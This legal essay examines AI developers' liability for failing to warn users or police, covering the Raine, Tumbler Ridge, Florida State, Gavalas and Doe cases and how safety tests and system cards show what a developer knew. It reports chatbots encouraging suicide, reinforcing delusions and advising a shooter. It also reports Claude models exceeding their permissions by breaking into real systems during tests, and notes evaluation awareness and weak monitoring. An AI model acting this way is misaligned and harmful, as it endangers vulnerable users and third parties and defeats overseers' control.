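Causation is also difficult in *Lyons*. A notice that ChatGPT may reinforce false beliefs would have helped Soelberg little, because he was already convinced that it was telling him the truth. His estate alleges that his mother and other relatives did not know about the danger, which resembles the Raines' argument about parents. But Soelberg was an adult, so his relatives had less power to stop him from using a chatbot, even if OpenAI had found a proper way to warn them.

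### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In August it had claimed more than 700 million weekly users. On that figure, over a million people a week show the signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about half a million show those of psychosis or mania.

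In September, Altman had estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and "still died". He assumed that a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT and took a tenth of the world's suicides, so the estimate doesn't show what the chatbot did to anyone. The Raines cite it as an admission of an epidemic. The October figures are much better evidence because they come from actual conversations.

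These figures prove that OpenAI knew by October 2025 that very many people in crisis were using ChatGPT. If it could have made the same count a year earlier, the figures may also help to show what it should have known then. They do not show that ChatGPT made these people worse. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal ones, and some of them may have found it helpful. For a failure-to-warn claim, the more important number would be how often ChatGPT responds dangerously when such a person writes to it.

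The same figures help OpenAI against a claim of concealment, because OpenAI published them. They are much less useful as a warning because, like Wyeth's vaccine leaflet, they are unlikely to reach the people at risk. Journalists and researchers may read an estimate on OpenAI's website, but a teenager using the app probably hasn't. Even if he had, he would learn how many other people are in distress, but not that the safeguards may fail in a long conversation.

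### The state attorneys general

State governments have mostly avoided having to prove how a warning would have affected a particular person. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in the public interest, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and the common law. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts. They share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common.

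Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

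Consumer protection statutes forbid businesses to mislead their customers. The usual test is whether a statement would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. When a state sues for penalties or for an order to stop the practice, it generally does not have to show that any particular person believed the statement, or that a true one would have saved that person's life. The Raines must prove what a warning would have changed in their home, but Florida can win by proving that OpenAI's claims would have misled ordinary parents. Florida's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a state also wants compensation for individual users, it has to connect the deception to their losses, which raises much of the same difficulty the Raines face.

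The federal government had a similar advantage in its racketeering case against the tobacco companies. But a state still has to prove that the company made a misleading statement, and New York lost to Exxon in 2019 because it couldn't.

The age rating looks like the most promising of the statements that the states challenge in the October suits. They complain that OpenAI rated its app as suitable from the age of 12 or 13, a specific claim that parents use when deciding what a child may install. They also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status. These look weaker, because few parents are likely to have chosen a chatbot for either reason. OpenAI may also have meant to keep the pledge when it made it, in which case it was not lying. The general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" seems to fall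 between these and the age rating. OpenAI could call it ordinary sales talk, but it would be hard to defend if the company's own tests had shown dangerous failures that it did not mention.

This route is also limited as a way to get people warned, because it punishes a company for what it says about safety, including half-truths, but usually leaves it free to say less. A state would have much less to sue over if a developer made no promises about safety, and the developer's users would know no more about the risks.

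The Raines have added their own consumer protection claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. They argue that OpenAI's practices break the state's criminal law against encouraging suicide and amount to practising psychology without a licence. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The court can order the company to change the practice or return what the claimant paid, but it can't award damages for a death. Adam had a paid ChatGPT subscription, so the refund would be small. An order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations about suicide would matter much more.

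## When a developer's own systems flag a dangerous user, 1976 to 2026

If a ChatGPT user plans to attack another person, a useful warning has to go to that person or to the police, because a warning inside ChatGPT cannot reach someone who never uses it. American common law rarely requires such a warning, since it imposes no general duty to control other people or to warn those they may hurt. For example, a man who overhears a murder plot and keeps quiet is usually not liable to the victim's family. The best-known exception comes from a case about psychotherapists.

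### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told the staff treating him that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that the staff decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police, orally and in writing. The police found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her, and let him go. He killed her, and her parents sued.

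In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the therapists could be liable for failing to protect their patient's victim. It relied on an exception for special relationships, under which someone with a particular responsibility for a dangerous person may have to protect others from him. Treating a patient creates that responsibility, even if the therapist has never met the victim, much as a doctor may have to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim.

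The police had questioned Poddar about the threat and released him. The court also held that they owed Tarasoff no duty to warn, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. This part of the ruling helps AI developers, since it shows that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty.

Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence. He doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it. Justice Clark, dissenting, feared that patients who expected their therapists to report them would avoid treatment or withhold information, and that this would lead to more violence.

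The court narrowed the duty four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. A young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, but had not said which child. The county released him into his mother's custody, and within a day he killed a neighbour's son. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the parents, the police or the mother, because he had threatened no identifiable victim.

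California put the therapist's duty into statute in 1985. The statute applies when a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A 2013 amendment renamed the duty a duty to protect, which therapists meet by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow but do not require them to disclose a threat, and four recognise no such duty.

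### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police.

The reviewers' conclusion is in dispute. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the claimants' allegation that OpenAI's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The claimants say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision.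 His denial does not address whether the reviewers wanted to call the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter of 26 February 2026 that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the reviewers thought the threat was credible but some way off. The attack came eight months after the review, which supports OpenAI's view that it was not imminent in June. The delay also shows the problem with requiring imminence, because a user may take months to carry out a real plan.

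Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026 she killed two members of her family at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

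The mother of a wounded girl had already sued in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Families and victims filed seven cases in federal court in San Francisco in April, and witnesses to the shooting announced another 30 in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on 21 September, also alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected their staff's advice, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. By November, 41 suits were before the federal court.

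OpenAI first tried to have the cases heard in Canada. In its motions, described in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company pointed out that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. These questions matter to causation, because the claimants must show that the police would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had called them. In *Tarasoff*, the police let Poddar go after the therapists called them.

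The claimants reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also argue that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, so the choice of court could determine whether the claims are worth bringing.

### Does *Tarasoff* apply to a chatbot?

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that they had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued that *Tarasoff* should apply because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

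OpenAI's lack of a therapist's licence should not settle whether it owed a duty. California's statute concerns psychotherapists, but the 1976 ruling rested on the common law of special relationships, which also covers people who are not therapists. OpenAI has a better argument that its relationship with a user is too limited to create a duty. A therapist examines a patient over time and can try to have him confined, while OpenAI's reviewers read some messages and can close an account. The court held in 1976 that the campus police owed no duty, although they had more power over Poddar than OpenAI had over Van Rootselaar.

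The claimants may not need *Tarasoff* if ChatGPT helped with the attack. Someone who helps to create a danger generally owes a duty of care, as Judge Kuhl noted in the social media cases. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed, and later advised her on improving it. If the report is accurate, it is harder to treat OpenAI as a third party that merely knew about the danger.

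OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. This defence is more relevant to claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to claims about the staff's decision not to call the police, because the latter are not based on anything the chatbot wrote.

The chat logs will be important evidence on all of this, and OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for advice on making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason for secrecy, partly because the press had already published so much. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and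 the province opposed it. Corley has not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

### Florida State, *Gavalas* and *Doe*

Other lawsuits test the same idea with different evidence of what the developer knew.

| Case | What the developer allegedly had | What it allegedly did | Who was in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | A flag for attack planning, and reviewers who saw a credible threat | Banned the account and told nobody | Not yet clear from public evidence |
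| Florida State | Conversations about guns that it never flagged for human review | Nothing | People on a university campus |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | 38 flags for sensitive content | Left the account open | Mainly the user |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | A flag for mass-casualty weapons, then a complaint from the victim | Banned the account, then restored it | A woman it could identify by name |

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, uploaded photographs of guns to ChatGPT, which identified the guns, explained how to use them, and told him how many victims would attract national attention (News4JAX, 2026).

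OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has moved to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The first argument is stronger here than in Tumbler Ridge, since nobody at OpenAI is thought to have read the conversations. Joshi would have to argue that a careful company's system would have flagged them. *Tarasoff* also covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised, but it involved a therapist who had met the patient.

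Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot entered into a romantic relationship with his son and encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. According to Lior, the complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks, and that Google did not restrict it even after he uploaded photographs of knives. A flag for "sensitive content" could mean anything from a suicide plan to a sad poem, so the number of flags matters less than what the flagged conversations contained and whether anyone read them. It is also unclear whom Google should have told about an adult user. Lior suggests that people could name an emergency contact when they sign up.

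The woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe comes closest to Tatiana Tarasoff's position. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe through ChatGPT that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. He allegedly used ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her, which gave her an "integrity score" of 26 per cent, and sent such material to her family and colleagues.

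On 28 August 2025 OpenAI banned his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologised. He then emailed the company a link to one of the reports, which had Doe's full name in the title. On 13 November she wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. His threats grew worse until police arrested him in January.

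Doe's lawyers overstate their case when they say that the employee who restored the account had reviewed conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". Their evidence for those titles is a screenshot the user sent about four weeks later, and Doe had no access to his chat logs. The original flag may also have been a false alarm, since the user wrote a great deal about breathing and suffocation. Even if it was correct, a flag about mass-casualty weapons is weak evidence of danger to a former girlfriend, and Doe's own complaint to OpenAI is much better evidence.

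Doe already knew the user was dangerous, so a warning would have told her little. She mainly needed OpenAI to close his account, which is why the difference between a duty to warn and a duty to protect matters to her. Her lawyers also plead negligent entrustment, the claim used against a person who lends a car to someone they know is drunk. That claim suits these facts because OpenAI allegedly took the account away and then gave it back.

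A criminal court ordered the man's release on 8 April 2026, and Doe sued the next day. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's complaint in November, unless OpenAI was referring to the man's release. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The temporary order protected Doe but did not decide whether OpenAI had owed her anything.

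### The case for a narrow duty

Lior proposes that courts create a limited duty to protect or warn, starting with conversations that a developer's automated systems have already flagged. She considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because people had also reviewed the messages. A chatbot company owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient, so confidentiality is a weaker reason for the company not to warn. Her approach would let courts apply ordinary negligence law without deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

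The argument from confidentiality is the least convincing part. Users can expect confidentiality even when the law protects it weakly. Many people tell a chatbot things because the conversation feels private, so Justice Clark's worry about patients applies to them too.

Lior accepts that violence is hard to predict, even for trained therapists. Content reviewers have less training and see only text. But this difficulty is a stronger objection to holding a company liable for a danger it missed than to holding it liable for one its own staff recognised. Mosk's version of *Tarasoff* would remove most of this objection, because a developer would owe a duty only if its reviewers had actually concluded that a user was dangerous.

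The lack of a named victim is a more serious obstacle in California because of *Thompson*. If Van Rootselaar never said whom she meant to shoot, OpenAI can argue that her threat was no more specific than the young offender's. The claimants' best answer is that a company can report a user to the police without knowing the victim's name, and the police can visit the user's home. But the *Thompson* court also rejected a duty to warn the police, so the claimants would have to distinguish the case or persuade a court to depart from it.

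### How many harmless people would a developer report?

In this invented example, a chatbot has 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter scans everyone's conversations, flagging 99 per cent of the planners and clearing 99 per cent of everyone else. Equally accurate human reviewers then read whatever it flags.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share who are dangerous |
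|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | 99,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Also judged dangerous by reviewers | 98 | 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |

A company that reported every flag to the police would report about 1,010 harmless people for each dangerous one. The filter performs well, but there are so many harmless users that the one per cent it wrongly flags far outnumber all the dangerous ones. For half of its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 100,000.

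Human review helps a great deal, but less than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the filter. Both read the same words, so both may mistake a short story about a massacre for a real threat. Review also takes a lot of labor. At these rates, a service with 700 million users, roughly the number OpenAI claimed in August 2025, would have about 7 million flags to check. At ten minutes each, checking them would take nearly 600 people a year.

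These figures support starting the duty at a reviewer's conclusion rather than at a flag. Even then, the police would visit about ten harmless people for every dangerous one. That might be justified to prevent a school shooting, but some of the ten would be unwell, and an unexpected visit from armed officers can itself cause harm.

### Surveillance and the incentive not to look

A broad duty would push companies to read more of what their users write, and Lior warns that governments could misuse what the companies collect. Such a duty might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, because a company that is legally compelled to search private messages may count as the government's agent. A duty limited to what the company has already found avoids much of this problem because it requires no new searches.

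But confining the duty in that way gives developers a reason to avoid learning about risks. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar, had people read her messages, and now faces 41 lawsuits that quote what those reviewers allegedly concluded. In Florida, where it allegedly flagged nothing for review, it can argue that it could not have known. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should review fewer conversations, or tell reviewers to close accounts without recording whether they think anyone is in danger. Developers have a similar incentive not to test their models.

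Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness when the risk of serious harm is so well known. Courts have done so for products, rejecting asbestos makers' plea that they didn't know of dangers they had never tested for. Requiring a company to watch its customers is a larger step. Developers also have their own reasons to look for dangerous users, including their reputations, so a narrow duty probably wouldn't end monitoring. A statute could further reduce the incentive to avoid looking by protecting companies that review flagged conversations in good faith and report credible threats, even if they sometimes judge wrongly. California's law for therapists is a partial model, because it spells out what they must do to meet their duty.

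### OpenAI's new reporting rules

OpenAI has since made it easier for its staff to refer a user to the police. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who may pose an imminent risk even if they never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered that account today.

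The claimants will want to use that sentence, but federal courts generally do not let claimants prove carelessness by pointing to safety improvements that a defendant made after the injury. However, OpenAI may have loosened the criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote that it had begun working on them with experts "several months ago". If so, the rule would not exclude evidence of that change, and the claimants could ask why OpenAI had not rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Solomon later said that the company would review earlier cases and report any that met the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

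Canadian ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its practices quickly. *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, an article in *The Conversation* by the health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026), argued that the company was offering internal changes in place of government oversight. His concern is reasonable, because OpenAI can tighten its criteria again whenever it likes. The promises could still have some legal effect as a voluntary undertaking, like the tobacco industry's promise of 1954, but a future victim would face the same difficulty in proving reliance or increased danger.

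## Safety tests, system cards and red-team reports as evidence of what a developer knew

Almost every claim against an AI developer depends on what the company knew, and its own tests are usually the best evidence of that. Developers test their models before release, keep huge records of how people use them afterwards, and publish some of the results. Lawyers for an injured user can therefore ask for particular documents. When Clarence Borel sued asbestos makers, his lawyers had to rely largely on medical research to show what the companies should have known.

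### One finding, from the test to the jury

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had "learned over time" that long conversations can weaken its safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the point the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Courts generally admit a company's own statements against it, so the families suing OpenAI hardly need an expert to prove that the weakness exists. But OpenAI didn't say when it learned of the weakness, so the families would have to find the date through discovery.

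| Stage | Documents the claimants would want | What they could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the failure | Dated test results, conversation logs, users' complaints | That the company knew before the injury |
| Managers hear of it | Messages, meeting notes, launch approvals | Which officers knew, which matters for punitive damages |
| The company decides what to do | Proposed fixes and warnings, their cost, reasons for delay | Breach of the duty of care |
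| The company publishes something | The system card or blog post, and earlier drafts | Whether the warning was adequate, and whether anyone removed bad news |
| The company repairs the model | Release notes, later test scores | That a repair was possible, if the court admits the evidence |

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester had measured the decline in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died. In a negligence claim, her report would probably be enough to show that the company knew, because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in doing their jobs. Whether the company breached its duty would depend on what it did next. It could easily defend spending two weeks checking that the result was real, but three months without a repair or a warning would be much harder to defend, especially if an engineer had proposed a notice that would take a day to add.

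If a vice-president wrote a message rejecting the notice because it might reduce use of ChatGPT, that message would be strong evidence for punitive damages. If the report never left the tester's team, the family might win only compensation.

OpenAI admitted two other weaknesses in the same statement. Its classifiers, which automatically score what users and the model write, sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. ChatGPT might also fail to recognize the danger when a user believes he is invincible after two nights without sleep, and might "subtly reinforce" the idea. This second example is closer to Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions than anything OpenAI wrote about suicide, so it could help his estate with Judge Seeborg's point about the particular risk. But OpenAI published the statement three weeks after Soelberg died, so his estate still needs an earlier document.

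A developer may also hold evidence of a failure for months before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An outside firm had built the tests, and Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

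Anthropic had the record of the January incident for about seven months. That is hard to call actual knowledge, since apparently nobody had noticed the incident. Constructive knowledge is more plausible, because a court would ask whether a careful company would have looked. Having too many records to read used to be a good excuse, but it gets weaker as AI makes them easier to read. Anthropic said its first scan was less thorough partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A court that punished the company for an incomplete first announcement would encourage other developers to delay their disclosures.

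The same reasoning applies when a safeguard fails unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If someone had been hurt in that time, the dispute would have been about how often a reasonable company checks its classifiers.

### One failure in 100,000 conversations

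Most failures a developer finds are rare. In an invented example, a chatbot has 20 million users who each have one conversation a day, and it encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations. One in every 1,000 of those failures contributes to a serious injury.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day | 20,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 200 |
| Failures a year | 200 × 365 | 73,000 |
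| Serious injuries a year | 73,000 ÷ 1,000 | 73 |
| Average user's yearly chance of meeting a failure | 365 in 100,000 | About 1 in 274 |
| Average user's yearly chance of serious injury | 73 in 20,000,000 | About 1 in 274,000 |

The last figure is about 3.7 injuries per million users a year. The vaccine in *Davis* carried a risk below one in a million, and the court still asked whether the person had a real choice. A chatbot user does, because he can avoid long conversations about his own distress or a parent can monitor them. The injury may also be death, so the developer should probably warn of the risk.

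The developer's best counterargument is that a general-purpose chatbot can fail in hundreds of rare ways, and users would ignore a list of them all. That is a good reason to warn briefly of only the gravest risks, but not to leave out this one.

The average risk can also be much lower than the risk to some users. If every failure happened to the 30,000 users in a suicidal crisis (0.15 per cent of the total), each of them would experience more than two failures a year, and about one in 410 would be seriously injured. A company that knew this would be in much the same position as the deodorant maker in *Wright*.

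If a product fails in one of every 100,000 conversations, testers who run 1,000 ordinary conversations before release have about a one per cent chance of seeing a failure. They would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance. A jury might well excuse a company for missing the problem at launch, though testers can find rare failures faster by concentrating on difficult conversations. The company could not rely on that excuse for long once the product was producing 200 failures a day on its own servers.

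The failure rate also depends on which conversations people count. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI updated GPT-5, its score for suicide-related responses rose from 77 to 91 per cent. The remaining nine failures in 100 could amount to only one in 100,000 across all conversations, if those as difficult as the test's made up one in 9,000 of the total. Claimants will quote the higher rate and developers the lower one, but the rate for difficult conversations is more relevant to a warning aimed at people in crisis.

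### Is a system card an adequate warning?

A warning has to reach the people in danger in a form they can understand, and a system card seldom does. Its readers are mostly researchers, journalists, competitors and companies choosing a model. Risk reports, which some developers publish separately, are even less suitable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, and one of the limitations in its contents list is "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", which means that models may recognise they are being tested more often than Anthropic thinks. This admission is candid and important, but it would be no use to a teenager who uses a chatbot for homework.

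Publishing a card still helps a developer against a claim of concealment, unless the card left out a worse result.

A chatbot's maker has much better ways to warn users than a printed leaflet. It can show a short notice at sign-up, and again when a conversation becomes long or turns to suicide. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. The suggestion may help users, but it does not include a warning that the safeguards become less reliable as a session goes on.

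When a developer sells access to its model to another business, which builds its own app, the system card may reach someone who can use it, such as an engineer choosing between models. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court said a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by relying on the buyer to warn them. The supplier must have warned the buyer or known that the buyer already understood the danger, and its reliance must be actual and reasonable. Under that rule, a clear card might be enough for a hospital group with its own safety staff. That is less likely for a two-person start-up making a companion app for teenagers, particularly if the developer could see that the app carried no warning.

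Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins partly to poor operational security and partly to two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. The organisations whose systems Claude entered were not using Claude, so those cards did not protect them. If one of them sued, the cards would mainly help its case, because they show that Anthropic knew of the tendencies before it ran the tests. Anthropic could reply that knowing about a general tendency is different from knowing that a test is connected to the internet. That is true, but the tendencies were a reason to check the connection more carefully.

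Unlike most manufacturers, developers also keep control of their products after release. OpenAI (2025) lists evaluation before release and monitoring after it as separate stages of its safety work, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes that help ChatGPT notice when danger builds up gradually. A company that can change its product after release has to keep its warnings up to date. A system card written for launch may become inaccurate after an update, and the developer may then have to correct it to avoid a half-truth.

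Control over a product after release also affects which remedy a court would expect. A heater company may only be able to send past customers a warning letter, but a chatbot developer can repair the model for everyone or withdraw it. If the developer could easily have fixed a failure, only warning users about it might not be reasonable care. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, gives up most of this control. That developer's position is closer to the heater company's, and they may not know who has a copy.

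### What a developer can keep out of court

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice but not the underlying facts. If a tester emails a lawyer to ask whether a 10 per cent failure rate creates liability, the email is probably privileged, but claimants can still obtain the test results and question the tester about them. The fraud exception that Minnesota invoked against the tobacco companies would also apply.

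A separate rule protects work prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Other people can sometimes obtain it if they have a substantial need and no reasonable way to get the information elsewhere. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions much more strongly. Routine evaluations should fall outside this rule, because developers run them to decide whether a model is ready. Hiring the red team through a law firm may not change that. After hackers stole Capital One's customer data in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over because it found that the bank would have obtained much the same report without a lawsuit.

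Trade secrets receive only limited protection in discovery. A court will usually make the company disclose relevant ones but may restrict who can see them, sometimes to the other side's lawyers and experts. A jury could therefore learn how a developer trained a model without competitors learning it too. The public may lose more from these restrictions than the claimant does. Confidentiality orders could stop families from sharing documents with one another, as they did in the tobacco cases.

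Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence may limit the Tumbler Ridge claims. Under the rule, claimants cannot use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise companies might hesitate to fix a dangerous product while someone was suing over it. The court may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a repair was feasible if the company disputes it.

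The week after its August statement, OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and introduce parental controls within a month. How far a family can use those changes depends on when the injury happened, and on which court has the case:

- Adam Raine died before OpenAI announced them, so a federal court would normally exclude them as proof of fault.
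- Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after the announcement, so Rule 407 would not protect OpenAI in a case like his.
- Both cases are actually in California's courts, where a state rule excludes later repairs as proof of negligence. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability, and later took the same view of warnings.

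Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore matters for evidence as well as liability. If Judge Schulman decides that it is, the Raines could use the parental controls to support their strict liability claim. If he decides that it is a service, they would be left with a negligence claim and would probably need another reason to mention the controls.

The better view is that Rule 407 does not exclude the August statement's admission of a weakness, because admitting a weakness does not fix it. The Ninth Circuit has held that the rule covers the measures a company takes, but not its investigation into whether it needs any. OpenAI might still try to exclude the whole statement as a warning that came after Adam's death. A judge could exclude the passages on planned improvements and admit the rest.

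### What outside assessors find

Some of the best evidence may come from testers whom the developer does not control. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do in nine of 43 test runs. The model's actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general release models, so the results are a poor estimate of how ordinary versions behave. They are still good evidence that Anthropic knew from 4 August what this model could do without those safeguards.

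METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks several times. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, mostly because of later evidence, but thought Anthropic's report did not support it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A claimant's lawyer could use that mistake, but it looks more like carelessness than fraud.

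The October review is more revealing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether models with aims their developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

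If weak monitoring later let a model do serious damage, those withheld examples would be among the first things a claimant asked for. They could show that Anthropic knew about particular weaknesses by August 2026, and from October the company also had an expert's criticism in writing. The examples are less useful as evidence of concealment, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review and did not, and because publishing them might have shown people how to evade the monitoring.

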